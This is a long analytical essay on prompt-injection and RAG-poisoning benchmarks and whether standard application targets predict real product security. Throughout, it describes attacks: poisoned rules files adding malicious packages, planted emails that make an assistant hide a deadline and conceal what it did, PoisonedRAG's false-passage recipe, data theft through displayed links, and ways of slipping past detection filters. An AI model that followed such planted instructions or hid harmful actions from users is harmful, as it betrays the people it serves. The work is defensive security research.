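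In one example, a coding assistant has read a rules file that an attacker altered and is about to write code. The attacker wants the assistant to include a malicious package, and an LLM judge checks whether the output adds the package or contains a plan to add it.

The benchmark has ten applications, each at three levels of protection. The first level has a system prompt with few security instructions. The second has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, more harmless data around the attack. The third adds a judge to the first level, and the judge is the same model that is under attack. The attacks came from players of an online game built around these applications, who produced 194,331 different attacks. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models with attacks from this collection, running each attack several times because responses vary. Models with stronger reasoning abilities were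 more secure, but larger models were no more secure than smaller ones.

One objection is that the harm often comes later. A malicious package does nothing until somebody runs the code, and a human reviewer or a permission check might intervene first. Conversely, a harmless-looking first step could lead to serious damage ten steps later.

Bazinska and colleagues argue that testing a whole agent mixes the model's weaknesses with ordinary software faults, such as badly set permissions. If few attacks succeed, a developer choosing a model can't tell whether the model resisted them or another component blocked the damage. They also argue that a model keeps nothing between calls, so whatever earlier steps contributed must be in the text it receives now. A tester can therefore represent a long attack as a chain of snapshots, one for each step the attack needs.

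The second answer shows that snapshots can describe a long attack, but estimating its success rate takes more. For an attack with two steps, the chance of success is

P(both steps) = P(first step) × P(second step, given the first).

In InjecAgent's data-theft tests, GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of cases and sent it to the attacker in 97.7% of those, so the whole theft succeeded in 31.9%. The two rates can be multiplied because Zhan and colleagues measured the second step only after the first had happened. Without this condition, separate snapshots of the booking and the email in AgentDojo's Paris hotel task might both show frequent success even if the agent never did both in one run.

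The b3 benchmark contains only single-step snapshots, so it works well for choosing a model but poorly for predicting losses from a finished product. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the components around the model play a crucial role in the security of real agents.

### Attacks from a public competition

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena) also collects attacks from the public, but it lets the agent continue for a full turn, which can include several tool calls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first edition, which had 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in which the agent writes code and 8 in which it operates a graphical interface.

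Each scenario starts from a prewritten conversation with one gap for the attacker's text. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the gap is in a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In scenarios with ordinary tools, a script or an LLM supplies the tools' replies, while the graphical scenarios use small web pages made for the contest.

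In most scenarios, an attack must pass two judges to succeed. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and an LLM checks whether the agent's final reply hides what happened, since a user who sees a warning might still limit the damage. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply passed the second judge in only about half of those, so its published attack success rate (ASR) is 8.5%.

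Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The denominator includes every clumsy first try, however. Counted by scenario, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The organisers left out four scenarios from a preliminary round.)

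Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, but they may be more skilled or patient than the average contestant. When the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, they succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time, about five times its competition rate, so the competition rates are not an upper bound on how often a good attack works.

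The reruns also showed that an attack's success rate depends heavily on which model it was developed against. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark made of attacks developed against weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

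The arena's results are consistent with b3's finding on reasoning, though the evidence is thin. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models, but ran Kimi K2 both ways and recorded an attack success rate of 30% with reasoning and 35% without. The results also showed no clear link between general capability and security, whereas AgentDojo's more capable models were easier to attack. One plausible reason is that even the weakest models in the arena could carry out the attacker's task, so a lack of ability no longer protected them. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that vulnerability rises with capability and then falls as models learn to refuse. Their example was GPT-4o, which was safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo when the attacker altered the user's request. Across all their attack types, though, GPT-4o was more vulnerable, at 64% against 54%.

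Gray Swan now runs the arena regularly, with rounds in late 2025, in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers planned new scenarios for each round. This keeps the attacks current, but a lower attack success rate in a later round could mean either stronger models or harder scenarios. Gray Swan has also set up a public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the code that companies use to run their agents.

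### Environments from 2026

*AgentDyn* (2026) extends AgentDojo to tasks involving GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. These tasks are more open-ended than AgentDojo's, so the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. *AgentDyn* has 60 user tasks and 28 injection tasks, which make 560 cases, according to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks.

The most important change in AgentDyn is that some of the outside text contains instructions the agent should follow. If only attackers put instructions in tool output, a defence can do well by discarding all of them. A shopping agent with this defence would also discard a shop's directions for returning a parcel. Nearly all the defences that had almost perfect results on earlier benchmarks performed poorly on AgentDyn. One of these, CaMeL, relies on detailed policies written for each suite. Its attack success rate on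 AgentDyn was zero with every model, but its utility was also zero, both with and without an attack.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) covers 14 domains with more than 50 simulated environments that imitate real applications, including their interfaces and databases. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents tools, so a company can test its own agent. An automated attacker called DTAP-RED searches for injections that work. Its results depend on the attacker's skill as well as the agent's resistance, so upgrading the attacker could raise the attack success rate (ASR) for an agent that hasn't changed.

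Even a realistic benchmark may not fit a particular product. *IPI-proxy* (2026) notes that benchmarks for web-browsing agents usually have the agent load hostile pages from an attacker's address. A company that restricts its agent to approved websites would have to loosen that restriction to run such a test, and would then be testing a different configuration from the one it uses.

The table compares the five main designs.

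| Design | Simulated part | Source of the attacks | Rule for success | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Working tools and data in four suites | Researchers' templates, which users can replace | A program finds the attacker's goal achieved in the final data | Attacks that build up over several user requests |
| InjecAgent | One fixed tool reply, plus an invented one for data theft | GPT-4 drafts that researchers corrected | The agent's next action is the harmful call; for theft, it also sends the data | Whether the user's task gets done; delayed attacks |
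| Agent Security Bench | Tools without parameters that return set sentences | GPT-4's attack tools and instructions in known injection formats | The agent calls the attack tool | Whether the call would have worked; utility under attack |
| b3 | The input to a single model call | Players of an online game | A scoring rule compares the output with the attacker's aim | Other components of the product; later steps |
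| IPI Arena | A prewritten conversation and one agent turn | Contestants | In most scenarios, a program confirms the action and an LLM confirms that the reply hides it | Attacks over several turns; harmful actions that the agent reveals |

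## The case for standard application archetypes

A company with a banking assistant can look up how models scored in AgentDojo's banking suite, but it has to guess whether the results apply to its product. One way to reduce the guesswork would be to agree on a few common types of application, specify each type precisely and publish a test target for it. Every score would then come with a description of the products it should represent.

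### What an archetype is

An archetype is a specified type of application that stands for many products, such as an assistant that searches internal documents and can send email. An instance is one concrete application of that type, such as a law firm's assistant that searches case files and emails clients. Testers can only attack instances, because an archetype is a description with no actual documents or mailbox. A public standard target is therefore also an instance, built to be typical of its archetype.

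A reference architecture is a recommended design for developers to copy, whereas an archetype should include the weaknesses that are common in practice. A benchmark suite is a collection of test cases with scoring rules. It can have tools, data, tasks and attacker goals, as AgentDojo's banking suite does, without any claim about which products its results apply to. An archetype includes such a claim, and several suites could implement the same archetype.

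### What a specification has to fix

The table gives a shortened specification for the help-desk assistant, with invented details.

| Item | Help-desk assistant |
|---|---|
| Components | Model, system prompt, document search, email tool, input and output filters |
| Data | 2,000 internal documents, including 100 from suppliers, and a staff directory |
| Privileges | Searches with the employee's own access rights; sends email to any address |
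| Injection surfaces | The body text of supplier documents |
| Attacker's access | Can edit one supplier document; can't see the system prompt or the employee's question |
| Legitimate workload | 20 IT requests, half of which require an email |
| Harms that count | The staff directory reaches an outside address |
| Versions | A date or version number for the model, prompts, tools, filters and documents |

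If a specification leaves one of these items open, two testers can both follow it and still get different rates. For example, "supplier documents" may not be a precise enough description of an injection surface. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a command-line terminal, also distinguishes whether the attack comes before, after, inside or in place of the existing text. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models on AgentDojo with two attack surfaces and found that the choice of surface can change which model looks safer.

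One component usually has to vary because it is the one being tested. To compare models, testers fix everything else and record which model version they used. To compare filters, they fix the model and swap the filter.

### The argument for archetypes

The case for a small set of standard targets rests on four premises:

1. Deployed applications fall into a few types.
2. The type largely determines which attacks are possible.
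3. Results on a standard target predict results on real products of the same type.
4. A public target stays informative after developers have tuned their products to it.

If all four premises hold, companies can use a few public targets to learn a good deal about products that nobody has tested in public. The premise about prediction has the weakest support.

### Published groupings of applications

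*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) groups applications by the job they do. Its ten case studies are a file assistant, a database agent, an email and calendar assistant, a customer-service chatbot, a booking assistant, a product recommender, a résumé screener, a chatbot that answers questions about medication leaflets, a medical diagnosis chatbot and a software engineering agent.

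*SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project of the US standards agency NIST, has five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and controls for AI developers. Only three of them describe LLM applications in use. The project selects security controls for each use case and doesn't build test targets. NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the title in October 2026 to comply with an executive order on terminology, so the new name doesn't indicate a different kind of system.

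In Singapore's starter kit, IMDA organises tests by five risks, such as data leakage, and by component, rather than by type of application. It is also developing separate guidelines for agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). NIST and Singapore therefore both separate agents from other applications, but neither distinction is easy to apply. The help-desk assistant, for example, mostly answers questions but also sends email.

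The best evidence on how real products divide into types comes from a pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 applications, nearly all already in use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) counts how many applications used an LLM in each of ten ways. Fifteen summarised text, 13 used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), 12 extracted data from documents, ten were chatbots that could hold a conversation, and only three used an LLM to direct an agent's work. The counts total 72, so the average application combined about four uses, and the 17 cannot be sorted into ten separate types.

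Some combinations must have been common, however. Of the 17 applications in the pilot, 15 summarised and 13 retrieved, so at least 11 (15 + 13 − 17) did both. By the same reasoning, at least six of those also extracted data. These uses are much alike for an attacker, because in each the application reads a document and outputs text. An archetype that covered all three could represent a large share of the pilot.

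This modestly supports the idea that a few types cover most applications. The sample was small, and about half of the participating organisations were in Singapore. Agents are probably more common now than in the pilot, which took place in early 2025 and included three.

### How far the type determines the attacks

The leaflet chatbot and the résumé screener both retrieve documents and answer questions about them, but they face different attackers. Drug companies write the leaflets under heavy regulation, so Beurer-Kellner and colleagues trust the documents. They worry about the user, who might get the chatbot to give medical advice or discuss competitors' products, which may be illegal. Job applicants write the résumés, so the screener's documents are suspect. Tests of the screener should therefore focus on attacks hidden in documents, which would be pointless in tests of the leaflet chatbot.

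In three of the ten case studies, the hostile text comes from the user's prompt. In four it comes from third parties, and in the other three it could come from either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose removing the user's prompt from the input before the model writes its final answer only in the three cases where the prompt is the main danger: the customer-service, leaflet and diagnosis chatbots.

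Even within one case study, the design changes what an attacker can do. If the file assistant can run any operating system command, an instruction hidden in a file could make it run malicious code. If it can only choose from a fixed list of commands and never sees their results, text in a file can't influence it. A catalogue of applications might list both versions under the same name.

An application's data sources, privileges and design are therefore a much better guide to the possible attacks than the job it does. Once a specification fixes these, the premise is close to true by definition, but a stricter specification also describes fewer products. If "RAG assistant" has to become "RAG assistant with some untrusted documents, the user's own access rights and unrestricted email", the few original types soon become dozens. Whoever writes the specifications has to decide which differences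 justify another target.

General-purpose agents are particularly hard to define an archetype for because they accept any task and so have no fixed workload. Securing them is similarly difficult. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that developers can secure agents built for one application but can't yet secure general-purpose ones.

### Whether results carry over to real products

There is very little direct evidence for this premise. A direct test would run the same attacks against a standard target and many real products of the same type, with the same judge and number of attempts, and compare the attack success rates. No such study appears to be public.

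The premise could also mean two different things. The stronger reading is that the standard target's attack success rate (ASR) is close to that of each product of its type. Suppose the target has an ASR of 12%, and five such products have rates of 2%, 4%, 9%, 15% and 30%. The target matches their average, but it overstates the first product's rate sixfold, and the owner of the last would think it safer than it is. The weaker reading is that a model that is safer on the target is usually also safer in a product, which would be enough for choosing a model.

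The most relevant indirect evidence concerns a single component, the detector that screens a tool's output for injections before the agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined 15 of these detectors. Liu ran the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's tasks without any attack to get outputs known to be harmless, then repeated the calls with attacks and labelled every output that had changed as injected.

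Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, by adding attacks to product names that an outside seller could write. The third test set, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and coding questions with attacks inserted. The table shows the share of attacks that three of the detectors caught when Liu set each to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
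|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

IMDA recommends BIPIA as a reference for indirect injection but notes that testers may need to adapt it. A company that picked the detector with the best BIPIA score would get one that, at the same false-alarm rate, misses nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks.

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.28 means that both benchmarks put (1 + 0.28)/2, or 64%, of detector pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Rankings by false alarms were much more similar between the agent benchmarks, with a tau of 0.67, or about 84% of pairs in the same order.

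These results are for detectors, and whole applications might be more consistent. But AgentDojo and τ-bench both simulate agents with ordinary business tools, so an archetype as broad as "agent with business tools" wouldn't have been enough to choose which detector to buy.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and also found that the rankings differed. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score for not carrying out harmful tasks, 0.89 out of 1, but one of the worst for resisting InjecAgent's injections, 0.32. GPT-4o mini's scores were roughly the reverse, at 0.31 and 0.89. These differences are weak evidence about archetypes, because the benchmarks measure different behaviour and their rankings need not agree. The relevant comparison, between InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered only five models and was inconclusive.

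Their study also shows the risk of attempting the direct test with a small sample. Across seven models, two of the benchmarks appeared to conflict, with a rank correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A trial on seven products could just as easily show a spurious pattern.

Two papers also give reasons to expect a gap between simulated and real applications. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help run computer networks, acknowledges that its synthetic tickets and logs limit how far its results apply elsewhere. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that in current benchmarks the agent's next steps typically depend only on the user's request, so an attacker can use a fixed text without adapting it to the situation. In a real product, the next step often depends on what the agent has just read.

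A standard target could be a good source of attacks to try on a product, even if its ASR is a bad estimate of the product's. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, some attack strategies worked across many scenarios and model families, so attacks that work on the target may also work on the product.

### Tuning products to a public target

Once a target is public, developers can test against it every day and keep whatever changes lower the ASR. Some of those changes will be real improvements, but others will overfit to the target, such as a filter that blocks the wording of its 30 attacks. The ASR alone doesn't show which are which.

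Overfitting can also be unintentional, because the target's documents and attacks are on the web, where developers collect training data. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, which probably explains much of the detector's 95.1% score.

Exposure to the attacks alone seems to matter less. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short separate prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't when they appeared inside tool outputs. Only nine attacks were new to it, so the comparison is rough. Horizon-Labs' detector, which led on both agent benchmarks, was trained on similar agent inputs, but its training data didn't overlap with any of the benchmarks. Training for a type of application can evidently help with targets the developers never used, as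 supporters of archetypes would hope.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, for example from a dummy address, an invented company or a famous attack text. The ASR could then be too low if the model behaves more carefully than it would with a real customer, or too high if it treats the harm as fictional and complies. Testers could check for this by running the same attacks in a version with realistic names and addresses, but a model might detect that this version is a test too.

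Supporters of public targets have three replies to these objections. One is to keep some variants of the target hidden. Suppose a product's ASR is 3% on 100 public cases and 12% on 100 hidden ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the hidden cases might be harder. Testers can check by running both sets on a model that predates the target's publication and so can't have trained on it. If the old model has the same ASR on both, overfitting is the likelier explanation.

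Liu used a similar control, testing two general-purpose LLMs as detectors, one of which had training data that ended six months before AgentDojo came out. That model caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks and the other caught 57.4%, so prior exposure probably wasn't important for either.

Hidden variants should differ in their documents and data formats as well as in the wording of the attacks, since PIGuard's training suggests that familiarity with the whole input helps. The variants also become less secret with use, because testing a hosted model means sending the hidden cases to its provider. Outsiders also can't inspect a hidden target for the kind of defects Wan found by reading the code.

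Another reply is to generate new instances automatically, with different company names, documents and tools each time. *INFUSE* does part of this by choosing a suitable place for each attack while the test runs. Generated instances make memorised answers useless, but they share whatever patterns the generator repeats. Wan's 1,597 web targets came from only 88 scenarios. If a generator changes the names but keeps one attack template, a filter that recognises the template would still score well.

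The organisers can also replace the target regularly, as Gray Swan does with the scenarios in its arena. To keep the rounds comparable, they would have to rerun earlier models on the new cases. If the ASR of an unchanged model falls from 10% to 6%, the new cases are easier for the model to resist, so the same fall in a new model doesn't show progress.

A target that never changes will probably lose its value once developers care about the score. One with hidden cases and regular replacements could stay useful, but somebody has to pay to maintain it. None of the three replies fully solves the problem of models that recognise tests.

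### Three applications that are hard to classify

A product that combines two archetypes needs additional tests for attacks that cross from one to the other, or an archetype of its own if the combination is common. For example, many coding assistants also search a company's documents. Suppose the retrieval target has two sources of untrusted text and one harmful action, sending email, while the coding target has three sources and three harmful actions, such as installing a package. The combined product has five sources and four actions, so there are 20 possible routes from untrusted text to a harmful action. Testing against the two targets separately covers 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11 of them. The other nine cross from one half of the product to the other, as when a poisoned company document makes the assistant install a malicious package.

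Whether a chatbot stays in the same archetype after it gets a new tool depends on the tool. The customer-service chatbot of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answers questions for a furniture shop from internal documents. A tool that looks up opening hours adds no new attacker or harm, so the chatbot stays in the same archetype, although it needs a new version number and repeated tests. A tool that fetches product reviews lets strangers put text in front of the model. A tool that files returns creates a new harm, since a customer might try to return somebody else's order. Either of these two tools should move the chatbot to a different archetype, even though its purpose and appearance stay the same.

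Multi-agent systems are probably too varied to form one archetype. NIST lists them as a separate use case, but its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) puts single agents and multi-agent systems in the same planned report. Five agents have 20 possible one-way channels between them, each of which can be present or absent, so there are 2^20, or about a million, ways to connect them. An attack's effect depends on those connections. If an agent that reads invoices can send free text to an agent that makes payments, an injection in an invoice may reach the second agent. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design in which one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and another has the tools but never receives the text. This split makes the system safer than a single agent. A specific arrangement, such as a reader that passes free text to a payer, could serve as an archetype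 instead.

### Testing only the actual product

The rival view is that standard targets are a distraction and companies should test the product they intend to release. The rules of AI Verify Foundation's pilot came close to this view, as they excluded proofs of concept and required an outside firm to test each application as a whole. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check the content of public-facing applications.

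A general test target is unlikely to include some of the risks that companies named. A fact-checking service worried that attackers would get it to label fraudulent messages as authentic. A developer of anti-money-laundering software needed the amounts, dates and names in its reports to be right. IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark. It recommends no public benchmark for data leakage because the test depends on what data the application can reach.

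The argument is convincing when a company is deciding whether to release a product. A 1% ASR on a standard RAG target doesn't show whether the company's own assistant can open the payroll folder. But a company usually has to choose a model before it has a product to test. Measuring what share of flaws a scanner finds also requires a target with known flaws, and real products don't come with a list of their flaws. IMDA itself values public benchmarks as a common reference point for similar applications, provided they represent the application's context.

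Product tests also add little to public knowledge, because companies have good reasons to keep the results private. The pilot's organisers didn't ask to see any, so the tests of 17 real applications produced no public rate to compare with a standard target's. A future pilot could ask each company to test a standard target alongside its own product, using the same attacks and judge, and to publish only the two rates, without its name. Seventeen pairs would be enough to detect only a strong correlation, since Wang and colleagues estimate that about 20 models are needed to reliably detect correlations of roughly 0.62 or more. The results would still be the first direct evidence on whether standard targets predict anything about the products they represent.

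## The retrieval-augmented assistant as a standard target

Thirteen of the 17 applications in AI Verify Foundation's pilot retrieved documents before answering, so a retrieval-augmented assistant is an obvious candidate for the first standard target. Published attack success rates for such assistants range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up retrieval and count attempts, so a standard version has to specify both.

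### From the document to the screen

Before anyone asks the help-desk assistant a question, its code ingests the company's documents and splits them into passages, or chunks. An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the employee asks about her broken screen, the code embeds her question too and scores every passage against it:

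score(*Q*, *T*) = Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

Here *Q* is the question, *T* is a passage, *f* and *g* are the embedding models for questions and passages (sometimes the same model), and Sim is a measure of similarity such as the dot product. The *k* passages with the highest scores go into the prompt. Many products add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the best candidates before this selection. The LLM then writes its answer and the interface displays it, turning any link or image address in the text into a working link or a picture.

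Four harms can result: a false answer, disclosure of documents the user is not allowed to see, data sent out through the displayed output, and an unwanted action such as sending an email.

| Step | What an attacker might control | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | A document the assistant collects, such as a supplier's leaflet or an incoming email | Any of the four, once a question brings the document up |
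| Splitting | Where the hostile text sits, and so which passage it ends up in | A false answer, if the split cuts a misleading claim off from its context |
| Embedding | Wording that resembles an expected question | A false answer, because planted passages displace honest ones |
| Retrieval | The question, if the attacker is a user | Disclosure, if the search ignores the user's access rights |
| Prompt | Instructions inside a retrieved passage | An unwanted action, if the assistant has tools |
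| Answer | False claims inside a retrieved passage | A false answer that seems to come from company documents |
| Display | A link or image address that the model copies into its answer | Data leaves as part of the address when the browser loads it |

Disclosure needs its own test because the attacker is often the person asking the questions, who doesn't have to plant anything. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) tested a defence that returns only passages very close to the question. Even when the threshold removed about half of the relevant documents, the attack still had an extraction score of 24.6%. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared such attacks under standardised settings and found that the results also depend on the format of the stored knowledge.

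### Three factors in one success rate

An attack through a planted document succeeds only if the search returns the document, the model follows it and nothing blocks the effect. The attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a product:

ASR = P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved) × P(not blocked, given followed)

Suppose the search returns the doctored leaflet for 90% of the test questions, the model follows it in 40% of those cases, and the filters and permissions let half of the effects through. The ASR is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. A second tester uses the same model and filters but a larger document store, where the search returns the leaflet only 30% of the time, so she gets 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. Her assistant looks three times as safe, although the model is just as likely to follow the leaflet once it sees it. A third tester pastes the leaflet straight into the prompt, the shortcut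 that IMDA allows, and gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a gap of this size. They altered Amazon product descriptions to make a shopping assistant recommend the products. The assistant retrieved ten products, then used Qwen3-8B both to rerank them and pass on five, and to recommend three of those. One version of the test guaranteed the altered description a place among the ten, while the other included it only if the search retrieved it.

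With a keyword-based retriever, a fixed instruction to override the model's task succeeded in 41.0% of cases in the first version, which skips the search, and 12.0% in the second, which includes it. The added instruction made the description a poorer match for the shopper's query, so it reached the final five in only 15.5% of cases instead of 65.0%. Once there, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 63% in the first version, so the overall fall came entirely from the description reaching the final five less often. Skipping the search doesn't always exaggerate the danger, however. An attack worded like the shopper's query succeeded in 44.5% of cases without the search and 48.0% with it.

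A larger document store doesn't necessarily make retrieval harder for the attacker either. The attack in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) worked as well on a collection of 8.8 million documents as on one of 36,000. Its success depended on how many other documents closely matched the question. Adding a thousand canteen menus to the help-desk assistant's store would leave the leaflet's chances of being retrieved unchanged, while adding twenty documents about broken laptop screens might push it out of the prompt.

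As with the two steps of InjecAgent's data theft, a tester can't measure each factor separately and multiply the results. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants sent hostile emails to a simulated email assistant. The main phase had about 371,000 submissions, of which 362,000 reached the model. In two of the four levels, the organisers always put the attacker's email in the prompt. The defences failed to detect 180,000 submissions. Of these, 7,200 made the assistant call its email tool, and 3,000 (0.8% of all submissions) did so with the right address and content.

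Detected emails triggered the tool in 19% of cases, compared with 4% for undetected ones, probably because a blunt instruction is easier both to obey and to spot. Of all the emails that reached the model, 11% triggered the tool and 50% escaped detection. Multiplying these rates gives nearly 6%, but only 2% of the emails did both. The third factor, the rate of escaping detection, therefore has to be measured on runs in which the model followed the attacker.

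### PoisonedRAG's 97%

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) plants false information instead of instructions. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and adds five short texts to the knowledge base. The attacker can't read the knowledge base or query the model, and in the stricter version of the test can't access the retriever either. Each text combines a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer with a part that gets the text retrieved, which in the stricter version is the question itself.

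The test used 100 factual questions and a knowledge base of 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia. For each question, the Contriever retriever supplied the five best matches to Google's PaLM 2. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Without an attack, it answered 70% correctly.

Two comparisons show that the attack needs both the question and the false passage. Texts containing only the question filled all five places in the prompt but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. False passages without the question filled about half the places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

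The 97% depends on several assumptions that favour the attacker:

- He knows the exact wording of the question. When Zou and colleagues had an LLM rephrase the questions, the ASR fell to 87%.
- He plants as many texts as the model will read. His texts took 96% of the places in the prompt, so the model rarely saw a correct passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.
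- Nothing stands between the answer and the user, so the third factor is 1.

An attack counted as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's replies by hand, its ASR fell from 97% to 92%, so this rule explains little of the result. The size of the knowledge base made little difference. The ASR was still 95% with 21 million passages, as one would expect if only closely matching documents hinder the attack.

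### Later benchmarks

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAG Security Bench and reran PoisonedRAG alongside 12 other attacks. It kept Contriever and five passages but used GPT-4o-mini, a different set of 100 questions and another measure of similarity. The retrieval score, which is 1 when the search returns every planted text and nothing else, was 0.96, as in the original test, but the ASR was only 62%. The change of model is the most likely explanation for the lower ASR, although the new questions and a different judge may also have contributed.

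Zhang, Xin and colleagues then added more passages that contained the correct answers, keeping the model the same. PoisonedRAG's ASR fell to 11% with a medium number of these passages and 3% with a large number. With the medium number, the retrieval score halved to 0.48, but the ASR fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. The correct passages displaced some of the planted texts and also made the model less likely to follow the rest. The ASR of CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to get more out of each planted text, fell less steeply, from 88% to 50% with the medium number and 20% with the large number. Testing a standard target with only PoisonedRAG would therefore make a knowledge base with many correct passages look safer than it is.

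Attack results also depend on other parts of the pipeline. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that many existing attacks become much less effective after reranking, and that results vary strongly with passage length. It also presents an attack that remains more effective after reranking and across passage lengths, so neither a reranker nor a particular passage length is a reliable defence.

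The best of the seven defences in RAG Security Bench was TrustRAG, which combines a filter with other changes to the system. It cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 62% to 5% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 27% to 68%. A filter for unnatural text only lowered the ASR to 60%.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, give reasons to doubt such successes. They surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and confirmed that eight, including RAG Security Bench, used planted texts that contained the target question word for word. A filter can learn to look for that repetition, which a real attacker could leave out. When they removed the question from PoisonedRAG's own texts, 93% of the texts still matched well enough for the search to return them, and the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. On medical documents, TrustRAG's first stage caught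 every planted text, but it missed 83% once the texts had been padded to a normal length.

Filters also discard legitimate documents. TrustRAG's first stage removed 24% of them on average across four collections. Of the 21 evaluations, 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold they used. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in filters that reject passages with too much overlap with the question. These filters can remove planted copies of the question, but they may also sharply reduce the quality of normal retrieval. For example, such a filter might reject a help-desk page headed "How do I replace a broken screen?" because it matches what employees ask.

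Attacks that use instructions have become less successful against newer models, though not as quickly as some benchmarks imply. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest and counted unauthorised tool calls. GPT-4o made one in 58% of cases, and GPT-5 with high reasoning did so in 22.8%. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, had an attack success rate of 32%, compared with less than 5% on benchmarks such as AgentDojo. The researchers also had an LLM write 500 new attacks in the style of the successful ones and tested them unrevised. These succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

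| Test | Retriever | Documents | Passages the model sees | Model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Contriever | 2.68 million Wikipedia passages | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97% |
| RAG Security Bench, PoisonedRAG attack | Contriever | Wikipedia passages, then two versions with more correct answers | 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 62%, 11% and 3% |
| Yin and colleagues, override instruction | Keyword search | Amazon product descriptions | 5, after reranking 10 | Qwen3-8B | 12% |
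| LLMail-Inject, main phase | Most recent or most relevant emails, depending on the level | Synthetic emails | 2 or 10 | Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% |

The last figure isn't comparable with the others because it is measured per submission, like the rates from Gray Swan's arena, while the other three are measured per question or product. The attack success rate in LLMail-Inject is much higher when measured per team. In the level that required data theft, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini behind a text classifier eventually got through, and 17% did so when all the defences were active.

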